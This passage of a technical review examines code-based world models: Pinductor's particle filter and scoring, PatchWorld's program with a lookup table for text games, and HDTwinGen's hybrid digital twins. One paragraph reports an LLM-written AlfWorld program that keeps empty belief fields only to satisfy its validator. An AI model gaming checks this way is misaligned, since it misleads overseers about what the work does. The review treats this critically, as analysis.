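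4. Each particle gets a weight according to how closely this matches the recorded observation.
5. The filter makes copies of the particles in proportion to their weights and goes on to the next action.

The result approximates the Bayes update, but a filter can run out of particles that fit the observations. When this happens, Pinductor draws new ones from the initial-state program, runs them through all the actions recorded so far and keeps those that fit.

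### Partial credit for near misses

Language models usually write an observation program that returns one exact view. Taken literally, such a program gives every other view a probability of zero, so one small mistake could eliminate all the particles. Pinductor therefore measures the distance d between the predicted and the recorded observation, and gives the particle a weight proportional to

exp(−d/κ)

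where κ (kappa) is a positive number that sets how tolerant the filter is. Suppose two particles are equally likely before the observation. The first predicts it exactly, the second is at a distance of 1, and κ is 0.5. The weights are exp(0) = 1 and exp(−2) ≈ 0.135. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12, whereas exact matching would have eliminated the second particle.

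The same two particles end at 0.993 and 0.007 when κ is 0.2, but at 0.73 and 0.27 when κ is 1. Six and colleagues used 0.2 for Minigrid, 1 for a block-stacking task and 0.001 for MineSweeper.

They also wrote the distance by hand for each environment, which took only a few lines of code. In Minigrid, the agent sees a 3 × 3 square of cells and occupies one of them. If m is the share of the other visible cells that the program predicts correctly, the distance is

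d = −log(m³) + 1 if the direction is wrong + 1 if the carried object is wrong

apart from a tiny constant that prevents numerical problems. If no cell is right, the distance is infinite. One wrong cell out of eight gives a distance of 0.40, which cuts the particle's weight to 13% when κ is 0.2. A wrong direction counts slightly more than two wrong cells and cuts the weight to less than 1%.

### The score, and what it does with chance

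A program's score uses the same distances. At each step, Pinductor averages −d/κ over the particles, using their new weights wᵢ. It adds these averages up over the steps of a recording, and then takes the mean over all recordings:

score = mean over recordings of Σₜ Σᵢ wᵢ · (−dᵢ/κ)

In the example with two particles, the step contributes 0.88 × 0 + 0.12 × (−2) = −0.24. A perfect program scores 0. Each recording's score has a floor of −100, so one very bad run cannot dominate the mean. The score excludes rewards except in MineSweeper, where hitting a mine shows up mainly in the reward.

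The score uses each observation twice, first to set the weights and then to judge the weighted particles, so a bad guess has lost most of its weight before it counts against the program. Six and colleagues point out that the score does not estimate the ordinary log-likelihood, and a calculation for the slippery corridor shows why this matters. Suppose predicting the wrong cell gives a distance of 1, κ is 0.2 and there are many particles. The real robot advances in 80% of tries.

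| Program's probability of advancing | Average score per try |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | −1.000 |
| 0.80 (correct) | −0.033 |
| 0.67 | −0.027 |
| 0.50 | −0.033 |

The score clearly separates the program that leaves out slipping from the correct one. But it barely distinguishes the correct program from one in which the robot slips half the time, and it ranks a program in which the robot slips a third of the time above the correct one. The log-likelihood that PoE-World maximizes would be highest at 0.80. Pinductor's score thus favors distributions that are too broad, as coverage does, but less strongly.

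### Pointing to disagreements

After scoring a set of programs, Pinductor sends the language model its code again along with the score, the views it predicted worst and any mistakes about rewards or endings. The prompt also lists situations in which the candidate programs written so far disagree. Nobody can say what the true next state was, but if five programs start from the same particle and action and split three to two, at least two of them must be wrong. The measure of disagreement is

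−(1 / log n) · Σᵧ (Vᵧ/n) log(Vᵧ/n)

where n is the number of candidate programs and Vᵧ is the number that predict the next state y. It is 0 if all the programs agree and 1 if each predicts something different. A split of three to two gives 0.42. The comparison includes actions that the agent did not take in the recording, so it can draw attention to rules that the data never test. It has no effect on the score.

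The paper prints one such prompt, for Unlock. One of the listed situations is an agent moving forward while it faces a key, where the candidates disagreed about one particle in ten. The language model's reply did not mention this. It mainly changed the initial-state program to build the wall between the two rooms explicitly, and the transition program still let the agent walk onto the key. Other replies may have made better use of the list, but the paper has no experiment that removes the list to measure its effect.

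The search keeps every candidate, usually picks a high-scoring one to revise, and asks for five new versions of it (fewer in MineSweeper). It then chooses the final program at random from those that score close to the best, except in MineSweeper, where it takes the best. The agent plans with this program and the particle filter, and each episode it plays provides a recording for further revisions.

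### Results with and without hidden states

Six and colleagues gave Pinductor and POMDP Coder the same language model, demonstrations and planner, but tuned one planner setting separately for each. Each task had ten runs of three episodes. The table shows the average reward, with the share of episodes won in brackets. The reward is lower when the agent takes longer. "True model" is a correct, handwritten program used with Pinductor's filter and planner. DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning agent whose world model is a neural network, also started from the demonstrations.

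| Task | True model | POMDP Coder | Pinductor | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 0.92 (100%) | 0.92 (100%) | 0.92 (100%) | 0.87 (95%) |
| Corners | 0.68 (93%) | 0.60 (80%) | 0.58 (83%) | 0.68 (97%) |
| Lava | 0.56 (90%) | 0.60 (90%) | 0.59 (83%) | 0.26 (39%) |
| Unlock | 0.75 (100%) | 0.40 (70%) | 0.36 (53%) | 0.62 (87%) |
| Four rooms | 0.38 (80%) | 0.28 (60%) | 0.43 (80%) | 0.48 (91%) |
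| MineSweeper, easy | 0.76 (60%) | 0.72 (67%) | 0.68 (67%) | 0.22 (20%) |
| Block | 0.26 (97%) | 0.35 (100%) | 0.16 (60%) | 0.17 (75%) |

On the five Minigrid tasks and easy MineSweeper, Pinductor's results are comparable to POMDP Coder's, but 30 episodes per task are too few to reliably detect a moderate loss from removing the hidden states. Pinductor's 95% margin of error is about 0.10 on Lava and 0.14 on Unlock. Pinductor did slightly better than the true model on Lava and Four rooms, probably by luck.

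DreamerV3 played 1,000 episodes in each environment and Pinductor played three, so DreamerV3 had about 330 times as much online experience. That figure compares only their budgets, since nobody measured how many episodes DreamerV3 needed to match Pinductor. DreamerV3 did better on three Minigrid tasks and marginally better on Block. Only Pinductor had a description of each task. Without the description, its reward fell to 0.38 on Corners, 0.24 on Unlock, 0.13 on Four rooms and zero on Lava, below DreamerV3 on all four.

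The language model's prior knowledge was not enough by itself. Programs written in a single request, with no revisions, won 8% of episodes on Lava and 5% on Four rooms, compared with 83% and 80% for the full method. The method also needed a capable language model. Replacing Qwen 3.6 Plus with the smaller Qwen3 14B reduced wins to 10% of episodes on Lava and zero on Unlock, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 did no better than Qwen 3.6 Plus.

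Better programs would not have helped much on the larger MineSweeper boards. Even with the true model, the agent won 3% of games on the medium board and none on the hard one. The hard board has about 150 billion possible mine arrangements, but the filter had only 80 particles.

### A rule that no demonstration settles

Block is a puzzle with six numbered blocks in three columns. The agent moves a gripper left or right, picks up the top block of a column or puts one down, until all the blocks form a sorted tower in the first column. The agent observes only the block in the gripper and the stack at the gripper's current column, and it isn't told which column that is.

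The 15 demonstrations came from a program that always solved the puzzle in the fewest moves, so the gripper never pushed against either end of the row. Such a move has no effect in the real environment, but a program in which the gripper wraps around to the other end fits all 780 recorded steps equally well. This rule is unidentified, meaning the data are compatible with more than one version of it, so any preference between the versions has to come from the language model.

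Block is small enough for Six and colleagues to compare each program with the real environment in all 105,840 states and for all four actions. Every program Pinductor used was exactly right, except that some were wrong about the ends of the row. In 19 of the 30 episodes, the agent had a correct program and earned 0.257 on average, almost the same as with the true model on those puzzles. In the other 11 episodes, the program had the wraparound rule and the agent earned nothing.

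The wraparound rule is wrong for only one transition in six, but those are exactly the moves a planner would choose. To get from the first column to the third, the planner moves left once instead of right twice, and the gripper stays where it is. In the failed episodes, 38% of actions changed nothing, compared with 6% in the other episodes.

Those episodes should have exposed the mistake, because an unchanged view after a sideways move contradicts the wraparound rule unless the two columns look alike. But the revisions did not use this evidence reliably. The two runs that started with the wrong rule kept it throughout. Three more started with a correct program and replaced it with a wraparound version after playing, and only one of these changed back in time for its last episode.

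Even the true model earns only 0.26 with Pinductor's filter and planner, so the wrong rule accounts for about half of the gap between Pinductor's 0.16 and POMDP Coder's 0.35. Six and colleagues attribute the rest to the time it takes to work out the hidden state from observations. Even if the same demonstrations had included the hidden states, they would not have shown which rule was right. POMDP Coder presumably guessed the rule correctly or learned it from its own episodes, where the recorded column would show at once that the gripper had not moved.

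A similar mistake did little harm on Lava. In the real environment, the agent can step into lava, which ends the episode without a reward. Half of Pinductor's runs ended with a program that wrongly treated lava as a wall. These runs earned 0.46 on average, compared with 0.51 for the exact programs, because a planner avoids lava under either rule. In the paper's example for POMDP Coder, the language model made the same mistake and corrected it after seeing a hidden state with the agent standing in lava. The false rule has low fidelity but nearly full decision usefulness in this task. If the agent could slip sideways, though, a planner using the false rule would treat walking right beside lava as safe.

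### Random layouts and continuous motion

An appendix reports tests on Minigrid variants that it calls stochastic. In the Lava variant, the agent's starting position, its direction and the goal change between episodes, in addition to the position of the lava. In the Unlock variant, the wall and the goal also move. Rewards were lower than in the standard versions, but Pinductor remained comparable to POMDP Coder.

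Six and colleagues interpret this as robustness to random transitions and observations, but the changes they describe affect only the layout at the start of an episode. After that, the same action in the same state still has the same result. This is a fair test of the initial-state program and of inference about a hidden map, but it doesn't show whether Pinductor could learn how often wheels slip. The standard versions of its tasks have no such randomness either. Curtis and colleagues did test noisy observations, in Tiger, but with hidden-state supervision.

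Pinductor's main tests also involve only discrete states and observations. In preliminary experiments on CartPole, where positions and speeds are continuous, both Pinductor and POMDP Coder did poorly. Some of the programs contained sensible equations of motion, and Six and colleagues suspect the difficulty lies in fitting the numerical parameters. A repair loop is poorly suited to estimating values such as the pole's length precisely.

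### Reading the programs

Pinductor's programs are short and easy to follow. The printed program for Lava has a transition function of about 30 lines, with a comment that lava blocks movement. Anyone who knows the game would notice the error immediately. The wraparound rule in the Block program is just as easy to see, but a reader would have to know how the real gripper behaves to recognize it as a mistake.

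The programs contain no neural network, but the agent's belief also depends on the particle filter. The initial-state program for Lava chooses one of six columns for the lava and one of eight rows for the gap, so under the program each of the 48 layouts has a probability of about 2%. But the filter starts with only ten particles, too few to represent every layout. The true layout is among these ten only about one time in five, so the agent depends on the filter to draw more guesses later.

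Similarly, the observation program returns a single exact view, but the agent treats it as the most likely of many. How quickly the agent abandons a guess that doesn't quite fit depends on κ and the distance, neither of which appears in the program the language model wrote. Both are easy to read once found, but their combined effect after 20 steps of weighting and copying is much harder to predict.

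Reading one program also reveals little about the next one. Six and colleagues sent an identical request for a Block program 50 times, with the same random seed. The first three replies were three different programs, and only 18 of the 50 (36%) were exactly correct. Programs can also change during use. In the three Block runs that lost a correct rule, someone who had checked and approved the first program would have been wrong to assume that the second was just as good.

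The Block audit suggests a partial remedy. Because the models are ordinary code, a computer can run an old and a new version on the same states and list every transition where they differ. A person would then need to read only the differences, which in those three runs all concerned the two ends of the row.

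## A program with a lookup memory for text it cannot predict: PatchWorld

Pinductor's agent observes grids of cells or stacks of blocks, and people listed the fields of the hidden state in advance. A text game comes with no such list. It answers each command with a few English sentences, and whatever they leave out stays hidden. *PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write programs for seven environments of this kind and to choose the fields of the state. Some replies, such as a shop's list of products, are hard to produce from rules, so a second version adds a table of remembered replies that override the program's wording. With the table, the predicted text was much closer to the real text, but the agent completed slightly fewer tasks.

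### Predict, write out, correct

In a kitchen in AlfWorld, the player may read that a drawer is closed but not what is inside it. PatchWorld's program keeps a belief about such things and updates it in a fixed cycle. In simplified form:

```python
belief = correct_belief(init_belief(), first_text)
for action, real_text in recording:
    belief = predict_belief(belief, action)
    predicted_text = readout_observation(belief, action)
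    belief = correct_belief(belief, real_text)
```

Suppose the belief lists an apple in a closed drawer, and the player opens the drawer. `predict_belief` marks the drawer as open, and `readout_observation` writes something like "You open drawer 1. In it you see an apple." If the game's reply mentions a mug instead, `correct_belief` parses the reply and replaces the apple with the mug. The rules about drawers are therefore separate from the phrasing, so an unusually worded reply need not lead to a new rule.

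The program returns one belief and one piece of text, so on the slippery corridor floor it would have to predict either that the robot advances or that it stays. Bai and colleagues leave probabilities to future work. The program for Wordle, where the player guesses a hidden five-letter word from hints about its letters, comes closest to a distribution because its belief includes a set of possible words. But it predicts the next hint using only one word picked from that set.

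### Repairing the program

Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, played the games to produce the recordings and also wrote the programs. Bai and colleagues used 60% of the game instances for the first draft, 20% for validation during repairs and 20% for the final tests.

The first prompt contains at most 60 recorded transitions. To choose them, PatchWorld groups commands by type, so that "take mug 1 from shelf 2" becomes "take object from receptacle", and groups replies by whether the command worked, did nothing, ended the game or only gave information. It then draws from each combination of command type and reply type in turn, so the prompt includes failed commands, which CASSANDRA also needed to learn preconditions.

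A checker replays the validation recordings and adds up the program's errors, each of which counts as

1 + σ/4

where σ ranks the type of error by severity. The language model receives 16 of the errors, a summary of what they have in common and the current program, and writes several new versions. PatchWorld adopts the best of these only if it lowers the total (or leaves it the same with fewer errors). Otherwise the search ends.

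In Maze, for instance, the first program treated any text containing "Success" as the end of the game, but the opening instructions include that word in an example. A patch made the check stricter and reduced errors from 127 to 109. Across all seven environments, the repairs removed 79% of errors, though only 6% in Wordle.

This acceptance test stops a patch from fixing a few cases at the expense of many others. Bai and colleagues say that it also rejects patches that merely memorize, but the 16 errors in the prompt come from the same validation recordings and include the correct answers, which a patch could copy. Only the final test data are therefore unseen.

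### A table for exact wording

PatchWorld-Simple is the program alone, and PatchWorld-Residual adds a lookup table built from the training recordings. The table maps each pair of an observation and a command, lowercased and with extra spaces removed, to the text that came next. It leaves out any pair that led to different replies, because otherwise it might give a Wordle player a hint about the hidden word from another player's game.

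PatchWorld-Residual returns the stored reply when the current text and command match a key, and otherwise uses the program's own wording. The program handles the belief updates in both cases.

The residual here is therefore a lookup table, so anyone can count how often it supplies the prediction, which is not possible with a neural residual that adjusts every prediction slightly. Averaged over the seven environments, the table covered 33% of test transitions, and its stored replies were almost always right.

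However, the 33% applies to commands that the recorded player chose. A planner also needs predictions for commands that nobody tried in that situation, so the table's share is probably lower during planning, though Bai and colleagues do not report that figure.

### Closer wording, fewer completed tasks

The measure of fidelity is token F1, which compares the words in the predicted and real text:

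F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the prediction + words in the real text)

It is 1 if the two texts contain the same words and 0 if they have none in common.

Bai and colleagues measured how useful each world model was for making decisions by testing them all with the same procedure. A ReAct agent proposes a command and up to four alternatives, and more commands are added from the environment's own list, up to a total of eight. The world model predicts the environment's reply to each command. A language model then compares the predictions and replaces the agent's first choice only if another command looks clearly better. Each episode lasts at most 30 commands.

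| World model | Token F1 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None (ReAct) | – | 74.4% ± 2.3 |
| Language model with three examples | 0.64 | 75.7% ± 0.8 |
| Word2World | 0.85 | 63.5% ± 1.2 |
| WorldCoder | 0.63 | 64.4% ± 2.9 |
| PoE-World | 0.63 | 69.3% ± 2.4 |
| POMDP Coder, adapted | 0.50 | 74.5% |
| Lehrach and colleagues' method, adapted | 0.29 | 69.3% |
| PatchWorld-Simple | 0.57 | 76.4% ± 0.8 |
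| PatchWorld-Residual | 0.69 | 72.9% ± 2.3 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations over five runs. (Without hidden-state supervision, POMDP Coder had to treat the text as the state.)

Word2World, which had the best predictions and the worst success rate, is a language model fine-tuned on recorded games to predict the next text. It was introduced in *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025). In the original experiments, it predicted 99.9% of AlfWorld's replies word for word, but it received a full description of the starting state, including things the player couldn't see. Bai and colleagues trained a smaller version, with 4 billion parameters, on their own recordings. Their agent's success rate was 11 percentage points lower with this version than with no world model.

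*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) also found, in a small experiment, that a poor world model can be worse than none. A planner scored 7.5 with a program as its world model and 0.0 with a language model predicting the states, while a simple rule without any world model scored 5.0. The planner treated any reply from the language model that it could not read as "nothing happens", so the 0.0 reflects both unreadable replies and wrong predictions.

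PatchWorld-Simple's programs used no tokens on predictions, while the language model in the second row used about 64,000 per task. Writing and repairing a program took about 450,000 tokens, so the program uses fewer tokens in total after about seven tasks.

### Why matching words and ranking actions come apart

Suppose the agent is looking for an apple, and it is in drawer 1. The real reply to opening the drawer is "You open drawer 1. Drawer 1 is open. In it you see an apple", which is 14 words if the numbers count as words. Here are two possible predictions:

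| Prediction | Words | Shared with the real reply | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| You open drawer 1. Drawer 1 is open. In it you see nothing. | 13 | 12 | 0.89 |
| Apple in drawer 1. | 4 | 4 | 0.44 |

The first prediction has twice the F1 but would send the agent to look somewhere else, while the second would lead it to the apple. The right choice depends on a single word, but F1 gives every word the same weight.

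Wording that is the same for every command can't affect the ranking. If a game repeats the player's goal in each reply, copying it correctly raises a model's F1 without helping the agent choose. Similarly, in CASSANDRA's tests, models with almost equal numerical errors earned very different profits.

*MemWM* (2026) tests how little word F1 reacts to serious mistakes. It takes real replies from three text environments and swaps objects or places in them. The corrupted replies still had an average word F1 of 0.925. AlfWorld replies with the wrong location had a word F1 of 0.920, but scored zero on a measure that extracts and compares the facts in the original and corrupted replies.

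The PatchWorld results show the most extreme contrast between F1 and task completion on TextCraft, a game about crafting items from ingredients. WorldCoder had an F1 of 0.88 and its agent completed 68% of tasks, while PatchWorld-Simple had an F1 of 0.28 and completed 96%. The TextCraft program printed in the paper checks whether the player has enough of each ingredient, which an agent needs to know before crafting something.

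This explains how fidelity and usefulness can differ, but not why the table would make decisions worse. Bai and colleagues found that the predictions for different commands were slightly more varied with the table than without it, which counts against the explanation that the table makes them too similar to compare. They suggest that the effect depends on which differences the selecting language model relies on, but they did not test this. The mixture of styles might also mislead the model, since one command may come with a full reply from the real game and the next with a terse sentence from the program.

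Ashok, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of the same split in *How To Train Your World Model*. They compared fine-tuned language models with ones that look up five similar past transitions before each prediction. In text adventures (TextWorld) and simulated negotiations, the lookup models were slightly more faithful on average, but the fine-tuned models earned slightly higher rewards.

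How an agent uses a model also matters. In the online shop WebShop, buying a product ends the episode, so Li and colleagues had agents simulate the purchase in Word2World first and go ahead only if it predicted success. This helped all seven agents they tested. GPT-4o completed 35% of tasks with up to ten such checks and 29% without. In Bai and colleagues' test, where Word2World compared up to eight commands at every step, it reduced success in WebShop from 56% to 23%. The two tests used different agents and training data, but checking one purchase is also much easier than ranking commands at every step.

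### How far the numbers support a trade-off

PatchWorld-Simple scores only 2.0 points higher than the agent with no world model, which could easily be chance given the variation between runs. The lead looks even weaker when the results are split by environment. "Coverage" is the share of test transitions found in the table.

| Environment | Coverage | F1: Simple | F1: Residual | Success: Simple | Success: Residual | Success: no model |
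|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld | 20% | 0.36 | 0.70 | 6.0% | 5.5% | 17.5% |
| BabyAI (grid world described in text) | 12% | 0.85 | 0.69 | 87.8% | 86.1% | 86.7% |
| Maze | 87% | 0.80 | 0.97 | 100% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| SciWorld (school science tasks) | 45% | 0.57 | 0.56 | 86.5% | 82.5% | 83.5% |
| TextCraft | 42% | 0.28 | 0.71 | 95.8% | 96.9% | 93.8% |
| WebShop | 0% | 0.53 | 0.50 | 58.5% | 56.0% | 56.0% |
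| Wordle | 26% | 0.58 | 0.72 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The tests used up to 200 episodes per environment, but Maze has only 26 instances. A fifth of that is five or six, and every Maze score is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests that the test used six mazes. With seven environments weighted equally, the result on one maze changes the average by 2.4 points. That is more than PatchWorld-Simple's lead over the agent with no world model, and about two thirds of the 3.5-point drop from adding the table. Without Maze, the averages would be 72.4% for PatchWorld-Simple, 71.2% for PatchWorld-Residual and 72.9% for the agent with no world model.

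Some comparisons with other methods also appear to rest on few episodes. Except in Maze, all the scores for POMDP Coder and for Lehrach and colleagues' method are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 episodes per environment. Neither method has a published standard deviation. PatchWorld-Simple's 1.9-point lead over POMDP Coder is therefore very weak evidence that it performs better.

The drop is also hard to attribute to the table because the two versions must differ in more than the table. In BabyAI, the table covers 12% of transitions and its replies have an F1 of 0.95, so adding it could not lower the overall F1 by even 0.01, but the reported F1 falls by 0.16. In AlfWorld, the table could raise F1 by at most 0.19, but the reported rise is 0.34. In WebShop, the table matched nothing, but the scores still changed. Most likely the language model wrote a separate program for each version,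 in which case some of the difference in success comes from the programs.

Bai and colleagues also added such a table to programs from PoE-World and WorldCoder. F1 rose from 0.51 to 0.66 for PoE-World and from 0.57 to 0.65 for WorldCoder. Success fell by 1.0 point for PoE-World and rose by 1.1 points for WorldCoder, both well within the variation between runs. So there is good evidence that the table greatly improves fidelity without improving decisions, but only weak evidence that it makes decisions worse.

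A follow-up, *VisualPatchWorld*, applies the approach to simulated navigation and robot control and reports a larger advantage over other code-based methods. Its programs averaged 69.0% planning success, 23.5 points above the best earlier method of this kind. Pushing objects remained difficult.

### Memory as a hint

A remembered transition can also inform the model's prediction instead of replacing it. *MemWM* retrieves rules and facts and adds them as hints to a neural world model's prompt. If a hint conflicts with what the agent has seen in the current episode, what the agent has seen takes priority. With this memory, the agent did better in seven of eight comparisons. In AlfWorld, success rose from 49% to 57% with one language model as the agent and from 51% to 56% with another. The training method also changed, so the hints may not account for all of the improvement.

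Ashok and colleagues also trained a model to use retrieved transitions, and it gave the best results in 17 of 20 combinations of environment and language model. In both systems, the network controls how much a memory affects the prediction. This may avoid the abrupt switches of PatchWorld's table, but nobody can then tell what share of a prediction came from memory.

### Taking the method apart

Bai and colleagues removed one part of PatchWorld-Residual at a time:

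| Version | Token F1 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.69 | 72.9% |
| No table (PatchWorld-Simple) | 0.57 | 76.4% |
| No repairs | 0.60 | 65.0% |
| First examples chosen at random | 0.49 | 60.0% |
| No parsed state | 0.56 | 48.4% |

In the last version, the program turns one text directly into the next without first sorting it into objects, places and possessions. Its F1 is almost the same as PatchWorld-Simple's, but its agent's task completion rate was 28 points lower. Maze alone can't explain the gap, since failing every maze would lower the rate by only 14 points. The table gives some evidence that F1 is a poor measure of usefulness, and this result gives much stronger evidence. It also suggests that PatchWorld's predictions are useful because of the readable part of the belief.

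The agent did far worse with this version than with no world model, even though the selecting language model was supposed to keep the first choice unless the predictions clearly favoured another. That safeguard evidently doesn't work well when the predictions are confident but wrong.

PatchWorld lost more accuracy than WorldCoder when predicting several steps ahead, with each predicted text becoming the input for the next step, although an explicit belief should help with this. Over five steps, PatchWorld-Simple's F1 fell from 0.56 to 0.40 and PatchWorld-Residual's from 0.69 to 0.58, while that of WorldCoder, which has no persistent belief, fell only from 0.63 to 0.57. PatchWorld-Residual's initial lead over WorldCoder therefore almost disappeared. In this test, PatchWorld corrects its belief using its own predicted sentences, so a badly worded sentence can damage a belief that was right.

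### Reading the programs

The printed AlfWorld program can't produce the kitchen example that Bai and colleagues use to explain their method. For "open drawer 1" it returns "You open drawer 1." without listing the contents. This is described in a code comment as a generic message "for now". The reply depends only on the command, so "take apple 1 from drawer 1" always appears to work, even if the apple is in the fridge according to the belief. An agent can't use these predictions to tell possible commands from impossible ones. But this can't be the only reason for the low success rate in AlfWorld, because all eight world models in the comparison made the agent worse there.

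The WebShop program gives every purchase the maximum score of 1.0, so it could not be used to check purchases as Word2World is. When the player moves forward, the BabyAI program wrongly leaves every object's distance unchanged, but most of the words in its prediction still match the real reply.

A reader can find all of these mistakes in a few minutes, but other parts of the code are more misleading. The AlfWorld belief has fields called `hypotheses`, `frontier` and `hidden_state`, whose names suggest that the program reasons carefully about what the player can't see. The program copies these fields from step to step but never puts anything in them. According to a comment, they are there to satisfy the validator, which counts missing fields of this kind as errors.

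To know what PatchWorld-Residual will predict, a reader has to search the table first, because a match overrides the program's wording. Searching is easy and gives an exact answer, but an entry records only what happened once before. The table covers 87% of test transitions in Maze, so the program's wording rules rarely apply there, but it covers none in WebShop, where a reader needs only the code.

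## Equations with a neural correction term: hybrid digital twins

A digital twin is a computer model of a particular real system, such as a tumour or an epidemic, that simulates how the system will develop and how it would respond to an intervention. A hybrid digital twin adds the output of a neural network to the output of a set of equations. The network adjusts every prediction, unlike PatchWorld's table, which either replaces the program's prediction or leaves it alone. The sum of the two outputs can be accurate even when the equations are badly wrong, so it isn't obvious how much a reader can learn from the equations.

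*Continuously Updating Digital Twins using Large Language Models* (2025) points out that specialists usually write the equations, which takes a lot of work. Holt, Liu and van der Schaar (2024) automated this step in *Automatically Learning Hybrid Digital Twins of Dynamical Systems*. In their system, HDTwinGen, GPT-4 writes the equations and the network as one Python program, then revises the program based on how well it fits the data.

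### A program that returns rates of change

For a lung tumour treated with chemotherapy and radiotherapy, a much simplified program might look like this:

```python
def rates(volume, drug, chemo, radio):
    d_volume = alpha * volume * (1 - volume / kappa)
    d_volume -= beta * drug * volume + gamma * radio * volume
    d_drug = chemo - delta * drug
    fix_volume, fix_drug = network(volume, drug, chemo, radio)
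    return d_volume + fix_volume, d_drug + fix_drug
```

The state is the tumour's volume and the drug's concentration, and the action is the day's two doses. The program returns how fast each part of the state is changing. Adding one day's change to today's state gives tomorrow's, so the program still defines a transition function. The Greek letters are coefficients whose values come from the data. For example, `delta` is how fast the body clears the drug.

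In each of 20 rounds, GPT-4 writes a program, and an optimizer fits the coefficients and the network's weights together by minimizing the mean squared error. GPT-4 then receives up to 16 of the best programs so far, with their fitted coefficients and error on each state variable. It writes advice on how to improve them and uses that advice to write the next program. GPT-4 is instructed to use equations alone at first, and to add a network only once the equations have stopped improving.

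GPT-4 did not follow that instruction closely. In one run on the tumour data, the first three programs contained only equations and had validation errors of 4.41, 4.23 and 2.90. Although the error was still falling, GPT-4 added a network in the fourth program, which had an error of 1.25. The twelfth program's error was 0.07.

### Accuracy from little data

Holt and colleagues tested HDTwinGen on six systems. Three are versions of a simulated lung tumour, and a fourth is a simulation of COVID-19 that follows individual people. The other two are short records of predators and prey, one of plankton over 102 time steps and one of hares and lynxes from 1845 to 1935. The table gives mean squared errors on test data, which are comparable only within a row. "Textbook equations" are standard models that an expert chose and an optimizer fitted. The transformer is a purely neural model.

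| System | Textbook equations | HDTwinGen, equations only | HDTwinGen with network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour, untreated | 904 | 59.4 | 4.41 ± 8.07 | 7.48 |
| Tumour, chemotherapy | 200 | 4.80 | 0.089 ± 0.045 | 0.348 |
| Tumour, both treatments | 6.39 | 2.42 | 0.131 ± 0.198 | 0.216 |
| Hares and lynxes | 346 | 337 | 291 ± 30 | 716 |
| Plankton (millionths) | 12,700 | 111 | 2.5 ± 2.2 | 37 |
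| COVID-19 | 7.88 | 5.92 | 1.72 ± 2.28 | 0.309 |

Adding the network reduced the average error by a factor of 13 to 54 on the tumours and plankton. It made little difference for the hares and lynxes, where the typical error was still about 17 on a scale that runs to about 150. The transformer did better than HDTwinGen on COVID-19, although Holt and colleagues say HDTwinGen has the lowest error throughout. HDTwinGen's lead is larger than the margins of error only for plankton and for the tumour with chemotherapy.

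The results also depend on the language model. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 raised the error on the tumour with both treatments from 0.131 to 46, far above the error of the textbook equations.

The equations help most outside the range of the training data. In one test, the training tumours started at up to 574 cm³ and the test tumours at 804 cm³ or more. HDTwinGen's error rose about tenfold outside that range, from 0.009 to 0.085. The error of a neural network that predicts rates without equations rose 150-fold, from 0.012 to 1.75, and the transformer's rose from 0.026 to about 11,900. GPT-4's first program, with its coefficients fitted, had the smallest relative increase, from 3.5 to 4.8, but it was much less accurate than HDTwinGen in both ranges. That program presumably had no network, since GPT-4 was prompted to write equations first.

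### A coefficient that the network can cancel

Coefficients matter because people want to change them. In a further test on COVID-19, a lockdown began on day 19, after the end of the training data, and cut the rate of infectious contacts by about 75%. Given only a description of the lockdown in words, GPT-4 lowered the contact rate in the program by about 70%, and the predictions then followed the new course of the epidemic. Holt and colleagues point out that none of the other methods could adapt by changing a single number. But this works only if the coefficient controls infections in the model. If the network had learned to supply half of the new infections, lowering the coefficient would not have reduced that half.

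Nothing in an ordinary fit prevents this. Suppose the corridor robot cuts its motor and coasts. Its speed is x, and the code contains a single term for friction, with a network r for everything else:

dx/dt = −a x + r(x)

Suppose also that the true rate is −x − 0.2x³, because extra drag builds up at higher speeds, and that the recorded speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The network can then compensate for any value of a:

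| Coefficient a | Correction r(x) | Size of the correction relative to the equation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −x − 0.2x³ | the equation contributes nothing |
| 1 | −0.2x³ | 13% |
| 1.12 | 0.12x − 0.2x³ | 5% |
| 2 | x − 0.2x³ | 44% |

Sizes are root mean squares over the recorded speeds. All four models make identical predictions, so no amount of data from this system can determine which coefficient is right. Statisticians call such a coefficient non-identifiable.

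HDTwinGen has no safeguard against this except the request to try equations first. It minimizes the prediction error and adds no penalty for a large correction, and it refits the coefficients whenever it trains the network. In the run described above, the fifth program shows what can happen. In the simulator that produced the data, the body clears half of the drug each day, whatever the size of the tumour. The program's equation for clearance, with its fitted numbers, is

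(−0.0288 + 0.00033 × tumour volume) × concentration^1.5

For a tumour of 1,000 cm³ and a concentration of 2, this removes 0.85 units a day, close to the true value of 1. For a tumour of 10 cm³ it adds 0.07 units, which would mean that the patient's body produces the drug. To match the simulator, the network has to contribute about −1.07, more than the whole effect. Anyone who took the equation at face value would conclude that large tumours break down the drug. The program's predictions of the drug concentration were nevertheless quite accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.016.

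In the same program, untreated tumours stop growing at about 1,030 cm³, but in the simulator they reach 4,850 cm³. The first program had the correct form for the drug, a constant times the concentration, but GPT-4 had fixed the constant at 1 instead of 0.5.

Wrong equations can produce strange coefficients even without a neural network. In a run on the plankton data, GPT-4's second program, which contained only equations, had a fitted growth rate of −0.013 for the algae, meaning they would die out even if nothing ate them. GPT-4 flagged this and advised keeping growth rates positive. Readable coefficients helped here, but in a hybrid model the growth rate could be positive and the network could still cancel the growth term.

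### The smallest correction

Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2020), in *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*, had already proposed a remedy. Of all the combinations that reproduce the data, their method, APHYNITY, looks for the one with the smallest network output:

minimize ‖r‖ subject to dx/dt = f(x) + r(x) on all the data

Here f comes from a family of equations, such as −ax with any permitted value of a, and ‖r‖ measures the size of the correction over the recorded states. In practice, the optimizer minimizes ‖r‖ + λ × (prediction error) and keeps raising λ as long as errors remain.

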